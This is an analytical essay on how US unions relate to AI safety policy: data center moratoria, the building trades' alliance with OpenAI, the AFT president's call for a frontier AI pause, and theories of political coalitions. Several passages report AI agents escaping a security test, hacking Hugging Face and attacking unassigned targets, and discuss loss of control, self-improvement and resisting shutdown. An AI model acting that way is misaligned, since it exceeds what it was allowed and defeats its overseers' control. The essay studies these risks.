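Shedlock is right that electricians earn their living from many short projects, and they earn the same wages even if a town complains that they came from another state. Shakir's argument depends on a forecast that AI will destroy far more jobs than data center construction creates, and that a ban would prevent those losses. If he is right, a ban would help the labor movement as a whole, but ironworkers who lose work this year would still be worse off than the clerks whose jobs it saves.

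In Maine, unions supported a bill to study restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban, which the governor vetoed. But the building trades have opposed milder measures elsewhere, including a proposal in Illinois that data centers supply their own energy and one in Virginia to end a sales tax exemption. The federal bill would allow no subsidies even after the ban ended, so some building trades would dislike its permanent rules as well.

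### The debate at the AFL-CIO convention

The AFL-CIO had to choose a position at its convention in Minneapolis in June. Shuler told Mueller that delegates had debated data centers on the floor and resolved not to set workers against communities. Asked whether this meant she would not support a data center moratorium, she answered "No". Later that month she told Punchbowl News that workers needed guardrails on AI but that a ban was not the way to get them.

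According to Bloomberg Law, the resolution the delegates adopted demanded union labor on data centers and said technology companies must pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for intellectual property protections and openness about AI in hiring, in line with the federation's wider program. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, defended the data centers in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), saying hospitals and universities would need them.

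Nelson thought the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions in one room to discuss how AI affected each industry, rather than a list of labor provisions to attach to whatever the companies built.

Chief Organizer's *Data Centers and Building Trades* (2026) argues that the split is overstated because the building trades are a small part of the labor movement. They are a minority, but not a negligible one. NABTU's 3 million workers equal about a fifth of the AFL-CIO's 15 million, although the NABTU figure includes Canadians. Their influence also extends beyond construction. Few AFT members would lose work under the bill, yet the AFT deferred to a federation that had to consider the construction unions.

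### The American Infrastructure Alliance

On 28 September five building trades unions and four companies launched the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, listed the members:

| Unions | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Electricians (IBEW) | OpenAI |
| Plumbers and pipefitters (UA) | Blackstone |
| Sheet metal and transport workers (SMART) | QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns |
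| Ironworkers | SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor |
| Heat and frost insulators | |

Nichols called the coalition "multimillion-dollar" but gave no total and did not say how much the unions would pay. It plans its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. The coalition wants to work with officials on data center standards in 2027 and hopes to head off construction bans in return. The companies supply money, and the unions can send members to speak at meetings where an OpenAI executive would be less welcome.

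They had reason to hurry, since opposition to local data centers had risen from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to polls cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). New York's governor imposed the first statewide data center moratorium in July, for one year, and the governor of Texas halted new grid connections soon afterwards. In the alliance's own Ohio poll, 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. The result reversed when the pollsters described data centers that promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but the poll didn't test whether voters would believe those promises.

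The standards Nichols describes apply to buildings, not to the models companies train inside them. This may explain the ironworkers' position. Their California district council registered support for both SB 1047 and SB 53, and their international union has now joined OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047. These positions are compatible because a construction ban would reduce ironworkers' hours, while a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan would not.

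### Who pays for a limit on computing power

Developers have built stronger models partly by using more computing power, which requires data centers. If Congress stopped construction, it would limit how much computing power developers could add, so they should eventually have to train smaller models or train them less often. Unlike SB 53, a moratorium would not depend on companies describing their own risks honestly, and inspectors can see a building site more easily than a training run.

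The effect could take some time, though. Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of capacity and uses 300 for training and 700 to serve customers. Its next model needs 600 megawatts. Under the ban, it could still train that model on time by shifting 300 megawatts from customers, leaving them 400. The model after that might need 1,200 megawatts, more than the developer has. So the ban would reduce sales first and block only the second model. Better training methods could delay the effect further.

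Construction workers, by contrast, would lose hours in the first week. The moratorium would also stop data centers that contribute little to frontier risk because they only run existing models for hospitals or banks. For the building trades this is a bad deal even if the danger is real, because they would lose work immediately for a benefit that everyone shares and that may come years later.

Unlike a construction moratorium, a limit on the size of training runs would fall mostly on developers. Construction for other uses could continue, although companies might order fewer data centers if they could not train larger models. The Sanders bill does not include such a limit, which would be harder to enforce than a ban on construction.

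### Proposals for reconciling the two sides

Shuler proposes building data centers with union labor and making the companies pay for power and water. The IBEW is likewise campaigning for strong labor standards instead of federal bans, according to MultiState. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told AP that communities should ask technology companies for what they need, such as money for schools. These measures could settle much of the dispute between construction unions and their neighbors. They would not address the concerns of nurses who object to what the data centers will run, or of people worried about catastrophic risk, because computing capacity would still grow.

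Jacobin's article in August made the more ambitious argument that the building trades could ally with opponents of data centers, because public hostility puts the unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. McManus's point about nonunion crews suggests that the threat to stop building is weak. But the companies also need political support, which is harder to replace. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that it was "helpful to have us in the room". A union could, for instance, refuse to speak for a project at the city council until the developer agreed to outside safety testing. As far as the published terms show, the unions that formed the alliance a month after the article offered that support in return for standards on buildings.

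The bill could also benefit the building trades. A trade association's survey suggested that about a third of data center construction labor is union, in line with commercial construction generally. If project labor agreements brought that share close to 100%, union hours could nearly triple once building resumed, and members could make up the hours lost in a one-year pause in about six months. But the ban has no end date, and it could not be lifted until Congress passed laws on job losses and wealth sharing, which it has shown no sign of doing. If the ban lasted five years, many apprentices would leave the trade.

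Other proposals would address the fear of job losses without restricting data center construction. Fain has proposed a 32-hour week, and Vishal Reddy, a union negotiator, suggested to Truthout that unions find out whether workers most want a four-day week, a basic income or dividends from AI. Sharing AI's profits is also a difficult compromise. When Mueller asked Shuler about AI companies giving shares to the federal government, she replied that it was not the federation's vision of how the economy should work.

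None of these proposals would pay construction workers for the time a ban kept them idle. Sanders's bill would make the companies share their wealth with the public, but only as a condition for resuming construction, after those workers had already lost wages.

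## The American Federation of Teachers and the call to pause frontier AI, 2026

In May 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) declined to support a data center moratorium, but on 1 December its president, Randi Weingarten, called for an immediate pause on frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities or build their successors with little human involvement. No leader of another large union appears to have asked for as much.

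### The declaration the AFT signed in March

After a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, Weingarten said the technology presented "serious concerns for democracy and humankind", according to an AFT release. At the time, she called for "both innovation and commonsense safeguards".

Weingarten moved closer to the AI safety groups through the Future of Life Institute. In early January 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark brought about 90 people to a private meeting in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Weingarten could not attend but helped draft the resulting statement, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. She told Nguyen that the AFT and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

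*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published on 4 March, contains 33 principles, two of which go far beyond SB 53. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The other would prohibit AI systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve", copy themselves or resist shutdown.

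The institute's release, Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), lists the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among the supporting organizations. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence, also signed, as did Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53.

Most of the other principles cover matters such as children, privacy, monopolies and chatbots that pretend to be human, so a union could have signed mainly for those. But signatories could add reservations. The Project Liberty Institute noted that some provisions, such as those on liability, needed elaboration. The labor bodies added no reservations, which suggests that their leaders at least did not object to signing the clause on superintelligence. The clause also had popular support, with 69% of the 1,004 likely voters in the institute's poll wanting superintelligence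 prohibited until proven safe.

Weingarten's explanation to Nguyen was mostly about political strength. The AFT could have pressed for child safety by itself, but she thought lawmakers would feel more pressure if several unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in.

### The break-in and the warnings from AI staff

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions on computers, broke out of a security test. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and attacked targets nobody had assigned them, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged in the council's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI had "effectively lost control of its technology".

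Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had gotten into other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases and Meta one, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents, but they were hard to dismiss because the companies themselves had acknowledged them.

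Employees of the AI companies were already organizing. By 30 July, more than 1,200 had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Few of these workers belong to a union, and they raised their concerns about what their employers make through the petition instead.

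In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years, according to The Standard's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity*. Days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The legislators behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies for an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a release from Scott Wiener's office.

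Later that month, Weingarten said warnings that "rogue AI agents could dominate and even extinguish humanity" were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reported her statement on 24 September.

The summer's events probably prompted this statement, given its timing and the phrase "rogue AI agents." They can't explain all of her concern, because she had signed a declaration against self-improving AI four months before the break-in. Her position became more urgent between March and December. The March signatories wanted to prohibit a kind of system that did not yet exist, but by December she wanted companies to stop some of their current work.

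The staff warnings seem to have mattered more to her case than the break-in did. In December she twice cited warnings from people inside the companies but described no particular incident. She also had recent warnings to draw on. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, Common Dreams reported.

### The December text, argument by argument

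Weingarten (2026) begins *We Must Keep Humans in Control* with what AI might do for medicine, science and schools. Her first argument against the companies is that, as any teacher knows, being able to build something does not give a person the wisdom or the right to build it.

She then turns to loss of control, arguing that AI development is outpacing people's ability "to understand, control or govern it" and that commercial competition rewards speed. She offers no technical evidence of her own, which is reasonable for a union leader who cannot test a model. Her case is therefore only as good as the judgment of the insiders she relies on.

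Some critics of the industry reject that judgment. In the same November debate over Wang's warning, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software. Weingarten's next argument partly answers this objection, because she also worries about who controls AI. She writes that decisions with profound consequences must never pass to machines "or to the handful of corporations that own them", and that no company should decide alone how much risk humanity must accept.

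She treats machines and corporations as one problem, but they need different remedies. Certifying that a model is safe could leave its owner as powerful as before, and breaking up the owner would not make the model safe. Her proposed pause addresses loss of control directly, but it addresses corporate power only by taking away the companies' decision about whether to proceed.

She next argues that this decision belongs to government, which must set enforceable standards because voluntary assurances are not enough. Competition between nations, she writes, is no excuse for failing to do so. This directly challenged President Donald Trump, who had told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. She does not explain how an American pause would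 bind developers in China, which is the objection opponents raise most often.

Weingarten raises workers' security several times, writing that the race shows "too little regard" for everyday workers' economic security and that neither workers nor their communities should bear the cost of the change. But none of her conditions for lifting the pause concerns jobs. Sanders's data center bill, by contrast, made laws on job losses and shared wealth a condition for lifting its ban. Under Weingarten's proposal, a company could release a model that replaced thousands of school clerks once an independent party had verified that its safeguards against catastrophe worked. This is good evidence that she meant the pause as a safety measure and was not using catastrophic risk to bargain over jobs.

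Weingarten's last argument is about pensions. She calls the AI bubble "an existential threat for AFT members' retirement security". Companies have borrowed heavily to build AI infrastructure, and investors have put very high values on a few firms with financial ties to one another. On 15 September the AFT wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to ask for an immediate investigation. Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for dangers to the financial system.

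If a teachers' pension fund held 10% of its money in AI companies and those shares halved, the fund would lose 5% of its value, and the public employers that pay into it might have to make up the difference. Here "existential" refers to the financial harm teachers would suffer if their pension fund failed, which is quite different from the extinction she warns about.

The pension argument also conflicts with the pause. Investors pay high prices for AI companies partly because they expect better models. If the government stopped work on those models, share prices could fall and heavily indebted companies could default, so the pause might cause the losses she wants regulators to prevent. She does not discuss this problem, but her best answer would be that the crash will be worse if the borrowing continues for a few more years.

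### What the pause would stop

Weingarten does not name a computing threshold, bill or agency, so it is unclear which companies would have to stop work. If a developer found that its partly trained model was good at explaining how to grow a pathogen, SB 53 would let the company keep training as long as it followed its own published safety framework. Weingarten's pause would require it to stop until its safeguards were enforceable and independently verified.

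A second developer's model might have shown no such ability, though nobody could be sure what it would do after another month of training. Whether the pause covered this model would depend on how broadly someone read the word "potentially", and she does not say who would decide. On a broad reading, every new frontier model would have to wait. Outside testers also can't check the safeguards on a model that no one has been allowed to train, so a workable law would probably have to permit some training for testing.

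The ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar problem. Weingarten defines this as a system changing and improving itself "independently", so that its progress could outrun human control. Anthropic said this year that its coding tool writes most of the code in many of its internal projects, The Standard reported. Engineers still direct that work, so the company could argue that the ban would not apply. A regulator who took "independently" to include any experiment an AI system chose for itself might stop much more. Legislators would have to settle what the word covers before anyone could enforce the ban.

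The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, already contained some of the missing detail. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

| | March declaration | Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Weingarten's call, December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must stop | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence for good, and advanced AI development for a time | Frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks |
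| What would end the halt | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | For the temporary pause, a federal agency with safety rules and a review process | Enforceable, independently verified safeguards |
| Recursive self-improvement | No systems designed to improve themselves autonomously | A target of the bill, according to Casar | Prohibited |
| Penalties | Criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm | Up to 20 years in prison, or the forced closure of a company | Not specified |

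The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, which partly answers the question about China. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) names AI company employees as supporters, but no unions. Weingarten's September statement came out around the same time as the bill, but she did not mention the bill in her December argument for a pause.

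### The president's words and the union's

In the December text, Weingarten calls for a pause in her own name. The title attributes the call to the AFT's president, and she writes "I am calling for" a pause. She uses "our union" and "we" when she describes the union's training academy, its school standards or the letter to Bessent.

Neither the AFT's convention nor its executive council appears to have published a resolution supporting a pause. Convention delegates met in July, before the September warnings, and normally meet every two years. The executive council makes policy between conventions, so it could adopt the call sooner. Until one of them acts, the AFT has no obligation to spend money or lobbyists' time on a pause, and a future president could drop the call.

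The ban on recursive self-improvement has more institutional support than the call for an immediate pause on development, which rests on Weingarten's authority alone. The AFT signed the March declaration as an organization, and Weingarten also signed it in her own name. The union had therefore already opposed AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, even if its officers signed without a members' vote.

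### The academy and the companies' money

The AFT runs the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains educators to use AI. The union received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Futurism pointed out in its report on Weingarten's appearance with Sanders in April. That total is small for a union of this size, at about $12 per member, but large for one training program.

Critics can object that the companies are using the money to buy access to schools, because teachers who learn on a company's product are likely to keep using it. They can also object that a union can't credibly demand strict rules for companies that pay for its work. Money from OpenAI and Anthropic is especially awkward, since their models were behind most of the incidents that alarmed people in the summer.

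Some people within the labor movement are also uneasy about deals of this kind. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from rank-and-file workers. AFT delegates were wary of AI tools in July. The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, had objected to the power of a few technology companies when it backed the data center moratorium.

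Weingarten defended the academy in the December text as independent and led by educators. She argued that teachers, nurses and public employees are already dealing with AI and need a say in how it enters their work. She also cited the AFT's AI Safety and Privacy Standard, which requires companies that want a place in classrooms to make binding commitments on student data and safety, with independent certification. She added that the pause did not mean cutting ties with companies that would accept "real, binding safeguards".

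The standard shows that she was already asking for independent checks in a field the union knows. It is weaker evidence that such checks would work for frontier models. School districts, not the union, buy most classroom software, so a company can ignore the standard if the districts do. The standard also covers student data and safety in schools, so a company could meet it even if its unreleased models escaped their test environments.

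Despite the donors' funding, Weingarten called for a pause on some of their most valuable work. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that the industry should slow down, so her position was less offensive to them than it would have been a year earlier. She still disagreed with them about the means, because Amodei had asked the companies to make commitments and she wanted legislation.

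She has not made the funding depend on the pause. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept developing the systems she wants to stop, the AFT could close the academy to them or return the money, and her sentence about companies that accept safeguards is consistent with either step. But she has set no deadline and named no company. Refusing the money would show much more clearly than another statement what the union would give up for frontier safety.

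### Which other unions have followed

No other large union appears to have joined Weingarten's call. She made it only in December, so it is too early to conclude much from the other unions' silence, but their earlier positions suggest how they might respond.

| Organization | Signed the March declaration | Known position on a frontier pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFT | Yes | Its president called for one |
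| SAG-AFTRA | Yes | None |
| AFL-CIO | No, but its Tech Institute did | None |
| SEIU | No | None |
| National Nurses United | No | Backed a pause on AI development by way of the data center bill |
| Electricians (IBEW) | No | None, but it opposes any data center moratorium |
| TUC | No | None |

The Verge first reported, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, that the AFL-CIO had signed the declaration. It then corrected the story because the signatory was the Tech Institute, a separate entity. The institute's interim director, Ed Wytkind, had earlier said that "technological progress and human dignity can and should advance together", according to an AFL-CIO release, which does not sound like a call for a pause.

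Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, and Weingarten were both listed as speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Sanders used the event to demand a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Shuler has given no sign of wanting either. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reported on Labor Day that the AFL-CIO was not trying to block AI, and quoted Shuler saying of its members, "What we are is anti-greed." In October, before the midterm elections, she was still focused on jobs, calling AI the greatest threat to them in a very long time, as the Swedish magazine Arbetsvärlden reported in *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). This was more than five weeks after the heads of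 leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown.

SAG-AFTRA is the union most likely to follow. It signed the declaration as an organization, and so did Jeffrey Bennett, the general counsel who had defended its support for SB 1047. At least 11 other signers listed SAG-AFTRA as an affiliation, several of them members of its local or national boards. The union had other reasons to sign, because the declaration also includes principles on labeling AI content and on the use of people's data, which performers have wanted for years.

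SEIU's absence from the list is more surprising, because its California council had registered support for both SB 1047 and SB 53. Evidently, a union can support a law that makes developers publish safety plans without asking them to stop work.

The building trades have the most to lose, because a pause on frontier models might reduce orders for data centers. Five of these unions are already allied with OpenAI against construction bans, so they have a reason to oppose Weingarten if she asks the AFL-CIO to support her.

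Even after the summer's incidents, California unions asked for much less than a halt to AI development. Their leaders pressed Governor Newsom to sign nine workplace bills, none of which would have stopped anyone from developing a model. During that push, on the Friday before Labor Day, Steve Zeltzer held a small "Stop AI" rally outside a San Francisco hospital. "There needs to be a halt to it," he told CBS News.

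No union outside the United States appears to have called for a pause, and none of the large foreign federations signed the declaration. Some governments have gone further than their unions. In late September, a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, arguing that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement. This was two months before Weingarten asked for a ban on it.

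## Shared aims or tactical overlap

Between 2024 and 2026, unions and AI safety groups backed some of the same bills and signed some of the same letters, and one union leader, Randi Weingarten, asked for much the same pause as the safety groups. This overlap doesn't show that they have the same aims. Evidence can distinguish shared aims from tactical overlap only if the two would lead to different behavior.

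### Three ways to end up on the same list

Two groups share aims if they want the same outcome for the same reasons and would make sacrifices to get it. Their overlap is tactical if they back the same measure for different reasons and would stop cooperating if their interests diverged.

A lot of cooperation falls between shared aims and tactical overlap. A union and a safety group may both believe that outsiders should check AI companies, while worrying about different harms. The union wants checks because employers buy software that misjudges people, and the safety group wants them because a developer might release a model that helps someone make a weapon. The two groups share a common rule, and unlike groups in a tactical overlap, neither would drop it when a particular bill stopped being useful.

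A safety group and a union that backed the same testing rule would disagree over what to test. Suppose a state pays for 1,000 hours of outside testing on each new model. The safety group wants to spend all of them on pathogens, hacking and signs that the model resists control, while the union wants to spend 400 of them on whether the model ranks job applicants fairly. Groups that shared the rule but not its aims would have this argument every year.

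### Layers of belief

The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, sorts people by what they believe rather than by what they sign. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, set it out in a chapter with Christopher Weible. They assume that specialists make most policy within a "subsystem", which is a subject in a particular territory, such as water policy in California. The specialists' beliefs come in three layers:

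- Deep core beliefs are about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, and how much to leave to markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to the whole of one subject. They cover how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose welfare counts and who should have authority. These are also hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs are about details, such as a program's budget or the rules in one statute, and people will give them up more easily.

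An advocacy coalition needs shared policy core beliefs and some real coordination, which can range from a joint plan to watching what allies do and adjusting to it. Agreement on one proposal isn't enough. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe, but still disagree on nearly everything else.

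Unions and safety groups share a core policy belief that governments should be able to overrule AI companies, but they disagree about the cause of the problem. Unions mostly blame employers who use AI to cut jobs and avoid answering for their decisions, while safety groups blame developers who race to build systems they may be unable to control. Weible and Sabatier found a similar split in California, where commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine protected areas but blamed different causes and coordinated separately.

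The framework also distinguishes organizations with an economic purpose from those that exist for a cause. In a study of offshore oil leasing, Jenkins-Smith and a colleague found that self-interest mattered more to the economic organizations. Safety groups exist for a cause, while unions have causes but also negotiate contracts. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) lists a related hypothesis, that leaders of cause-based groups have less freedom in the positions they express. If so, a union president can take a strong position on a subject outside her members' contracts, because they judge her mainly on pay and conditions. Weingarten's call for a pause would then be weak evidence of what the AFT's members believe.

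One of the framework's main hypotheses is that allies and opponents in a major controversy stay much the same for about a decade, but Weible and Nohrstedt report that case studies have found both loyalty and defection. They also advise researchers to examine periods of ten years or more. Unions' record on frontier AI safety laws covers less than three years, which is too short to show which of their beliefs are settled.

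### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a more suspicious account of alliances. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because drinkers then have nowhere else to buy alcohol. Yandle thought industry and labor both want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change, and losses that threaten profits and jobs.

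Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that social regulation lasts only if both kinds of group demand it. Baptists supply the public justification, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Bootleggers also care about the details of a rule. They would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want less competition without losing customers.

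Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for why three labor organizations backed SB 53. The law offers unions almost no financial benefit, and gives labor only a few unpaid seats on the body that plans CalCompute. It is therefore a weak example of a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, in which unions would support regulation for gain and safety groups would support it on principle. The theory better fits the Teamsters' demand for a human operator in driverless trucks, where the union makes the safety argument and its members would get the jobs.

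Developers could also be the bootleggers in Yandle's sense, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But one sign Yandle lists is stricter rules for newcomers than for existing firms, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is hard to prove wrong because almost any successful law benefits somebody. Yandle himself wrote that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". The theory is most useful for asking whether a group would still support the bill without the clause that benefits it.

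### What each answer predicts

| | Shared aims | Common rule | Tactical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Support from the drafting stage | Support while the bill contains outside checks | Support late, or when the bill touches the group's own interests |
| Resources | Sponsorship or repeated lobbying | Some lobbying, mostly to defend the checks | A letter |
| Reasons given | The same harms | The same rule, different harms | Harms to the group's own members, or none |
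| Support for the other side's bills | Yes, without being asked | Yes, where a bill has similar checks | Only in a trade or against a common enemy |
| When costs fall on members | Stays, and seeks compensation for them | Defends the checks but fights the costs | Leaves |

The last row is the most informative, because any group can afford a letter.

The Trades Union Congress did not share the safety groups' aims in 2023. It organized a letter that called existential risks remote, and its draft bill put no duties on frontier developers. However, its proposal that employers assess AI systems before using them fits a rule that both could support.

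SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047 looks tactical because the union sent it after both houses had voted and complained mainly about deepfakes. But several of the union's leaders pressed Newsom on the bill again after he had signed the union's own bills, which fits shared aims better.

SB 53 is harder to classify because the three labor organizations' reasons are not in the public record. One test is how they responded to the 2025 amendments, which removed the outside audits and then the protection for contractors. A group that cared mainly about checks on companies might have protested, but none of the three appears to have done so publicly. Still, they had only days to react to the last changes, and they may have disliked the amendments but wanted the bill anyway.

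SB 53's sponsors stayed out of the campaign for SB 7, and most of the unions behind SB 7 did not register support for SB 53. This counts against shared aims, although groups with shared aims might also have kept to their own subjects because they were busy.

Preemption is the least useful case for choosing among the three answers. It threatened both unions' and AI safety groups' laws, so we would expect joint letters against it under all three. The FRONTIER Act is a better test because it would mostly block frontier AI laws. Unions that fought it would be defending the safety groups' laws, but the unions' position on the act is still unclear.

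The data center moratorium threatened some union members' work. The building trades fought it and the AFL-CIO rejected it, as one would expect if unions' support for AI safety legislation is tactical. National Nurses United backed it, but nurses would lose no work. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because an electrician who fears frontier models could still oppose the moratorium and prefer a limit on training runs, which would leave most of her hours intact.

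Weingarten's own statements come closest to showing shared aims. In her 20 September column for the American Federation of Teachers, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she asked officials to make safety as important as innovation, and ten weeks later she asked for a halt. She did not tie the halt to jobs, but her union has not yet had to give anything up for it.

### The same companies, and people in charge of them

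The best argument for shared aims is that both camps are trying to restrain the same few companies. At the unions' news conference in February 2026, Lorena Gonzalez complained of "the Big Tech billionaires that are trying to buy our government", according to *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom*, a story reprinted on a California state senator's website. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, made much the same complaint from the safety side in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He called worries about jobs, surveillance and data centers the "symptoms" and said the disease was unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power in their companies.

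A reader who commented on the Transformer article thought this confused two problems. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against its overseers, whoever they are. A model owned by a cooperative of nurses could escape a test just as OpenAI's agents did. The reader is right about the danger, but any remedy would still need a government that can overrule the companies, so the two camps have at least that aim in common.

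Human control is another apparent link, but a weaker one. Unions want a person to decide whether to fire someone, while safety groups want people to be able to stop a model. A manager who confirms a dismissal under SB 947 has no power to shut down a model.

The two concerns overlap in the idea of gradual disempowerment. On this view, people could gradually lose their influence as companies and governments come to need them less, even if no AI system breaks out. Job losses would then be part of the catastrophe, and a rule that keeps people in charge of decisions would be a safety measure. Safety groups that take this seriously have a good reason to support the unions' workplace laws. SB 53 would not address gradual disempowerment because it counts only single incidents.

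Unions could probably help most with whistleblowing. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that staff should be more cautious than managers, because the company gets most of the profit from a powerful model while everybody shares the risk. Union contracts usually improve job security, which would make it easier for staff to speak out.

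Others disagreed. One had talked to employees at the major labs and thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. Another expected AI workers' unions to act like fossil fuel unions and push for quick sales. A union that slowed one company might also let a nonunion rival get ahead.

The participant who favored organizing suggested a looser association across companies, like the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Such an association could grow without winning a workplace vote. The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition somewhat resembles this, and the number of signatures suggests that many staff are now worried. Less encouragingly, the established unions appear to have said nothing about SB 53's contractors.

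### A common rule in the classroom

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has negotiated something like a common rule for AI companies, but it applies to schools. *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site Pressian, reports that the AFT and its New York City affiliate signed a safety and privacy agreement with Microsoft on 9 September and a matching one with Anthropic in November, and were also negotiating with OpenAI.

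The 30-page Anthropic agreement requires the company to explain in plain language how a product works, what data it was trained on and how it is known to fail. The company can't quietly add new functions later. The agreement also bans companion chatbots, eye tracking and software that infers emotions. Remedies for a breach include ending the contract, damages and a court injunction.

Safety groups would like a frontier AI law to include several of these terms, especially disclosure of known failures and penalties that a court can enforce. But the unions were protecting pupils' data and teachers' judgment, and the main product covered so far is a tool for teachers. The terms do not automatically cover other companies' apps that run on Anthropic's models.

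The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union's arrangement with Microsoft because the company helps fund the AFT's training academy. The site is generally hostile to union leaders, but the funding is a fair reason for doubt. Still, if Microsoft had only wanted good publicity, it probably would have avoided terms that let others sue it.

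The article in Pressian praises the unions for bargaining over the conditions on which schools use AI rather than over whether to use it. A few weeks after the Anthropic agreement, however, Weingarten asked for a pause on developing some frontier systems. The two positions are compatible, since a school can use today's model safely while its maker stops work on a dangerous one, but most of the union's practical work so far has been on conditions of use.

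### Cheap letters and separate agendas

The argument against shared aims rests mostly on how unions spend their time. The Markup reported in *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle* (2025) that more than 200 union members and technologists met in Sacramento in January 2025 to discuss how AI threatens workers and to prepare for coming fights, including possible strikes. Unions have never held a comparable meeting for a frontier bill, though few organizations work that hard on another group's bill.

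Labor researchers tend to leave frontier risk to others. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, Patrick Oakford argues that workers need much stronger bargaining power and that policymakers who focus on AI neglect labor reform. He wants Congress to lift the preemption that federal labor law imposes on states, so that unions can more easily bargain over AI with several employers at once. Unions care a great deal about that change, but safety groups have no obvious stake in it.

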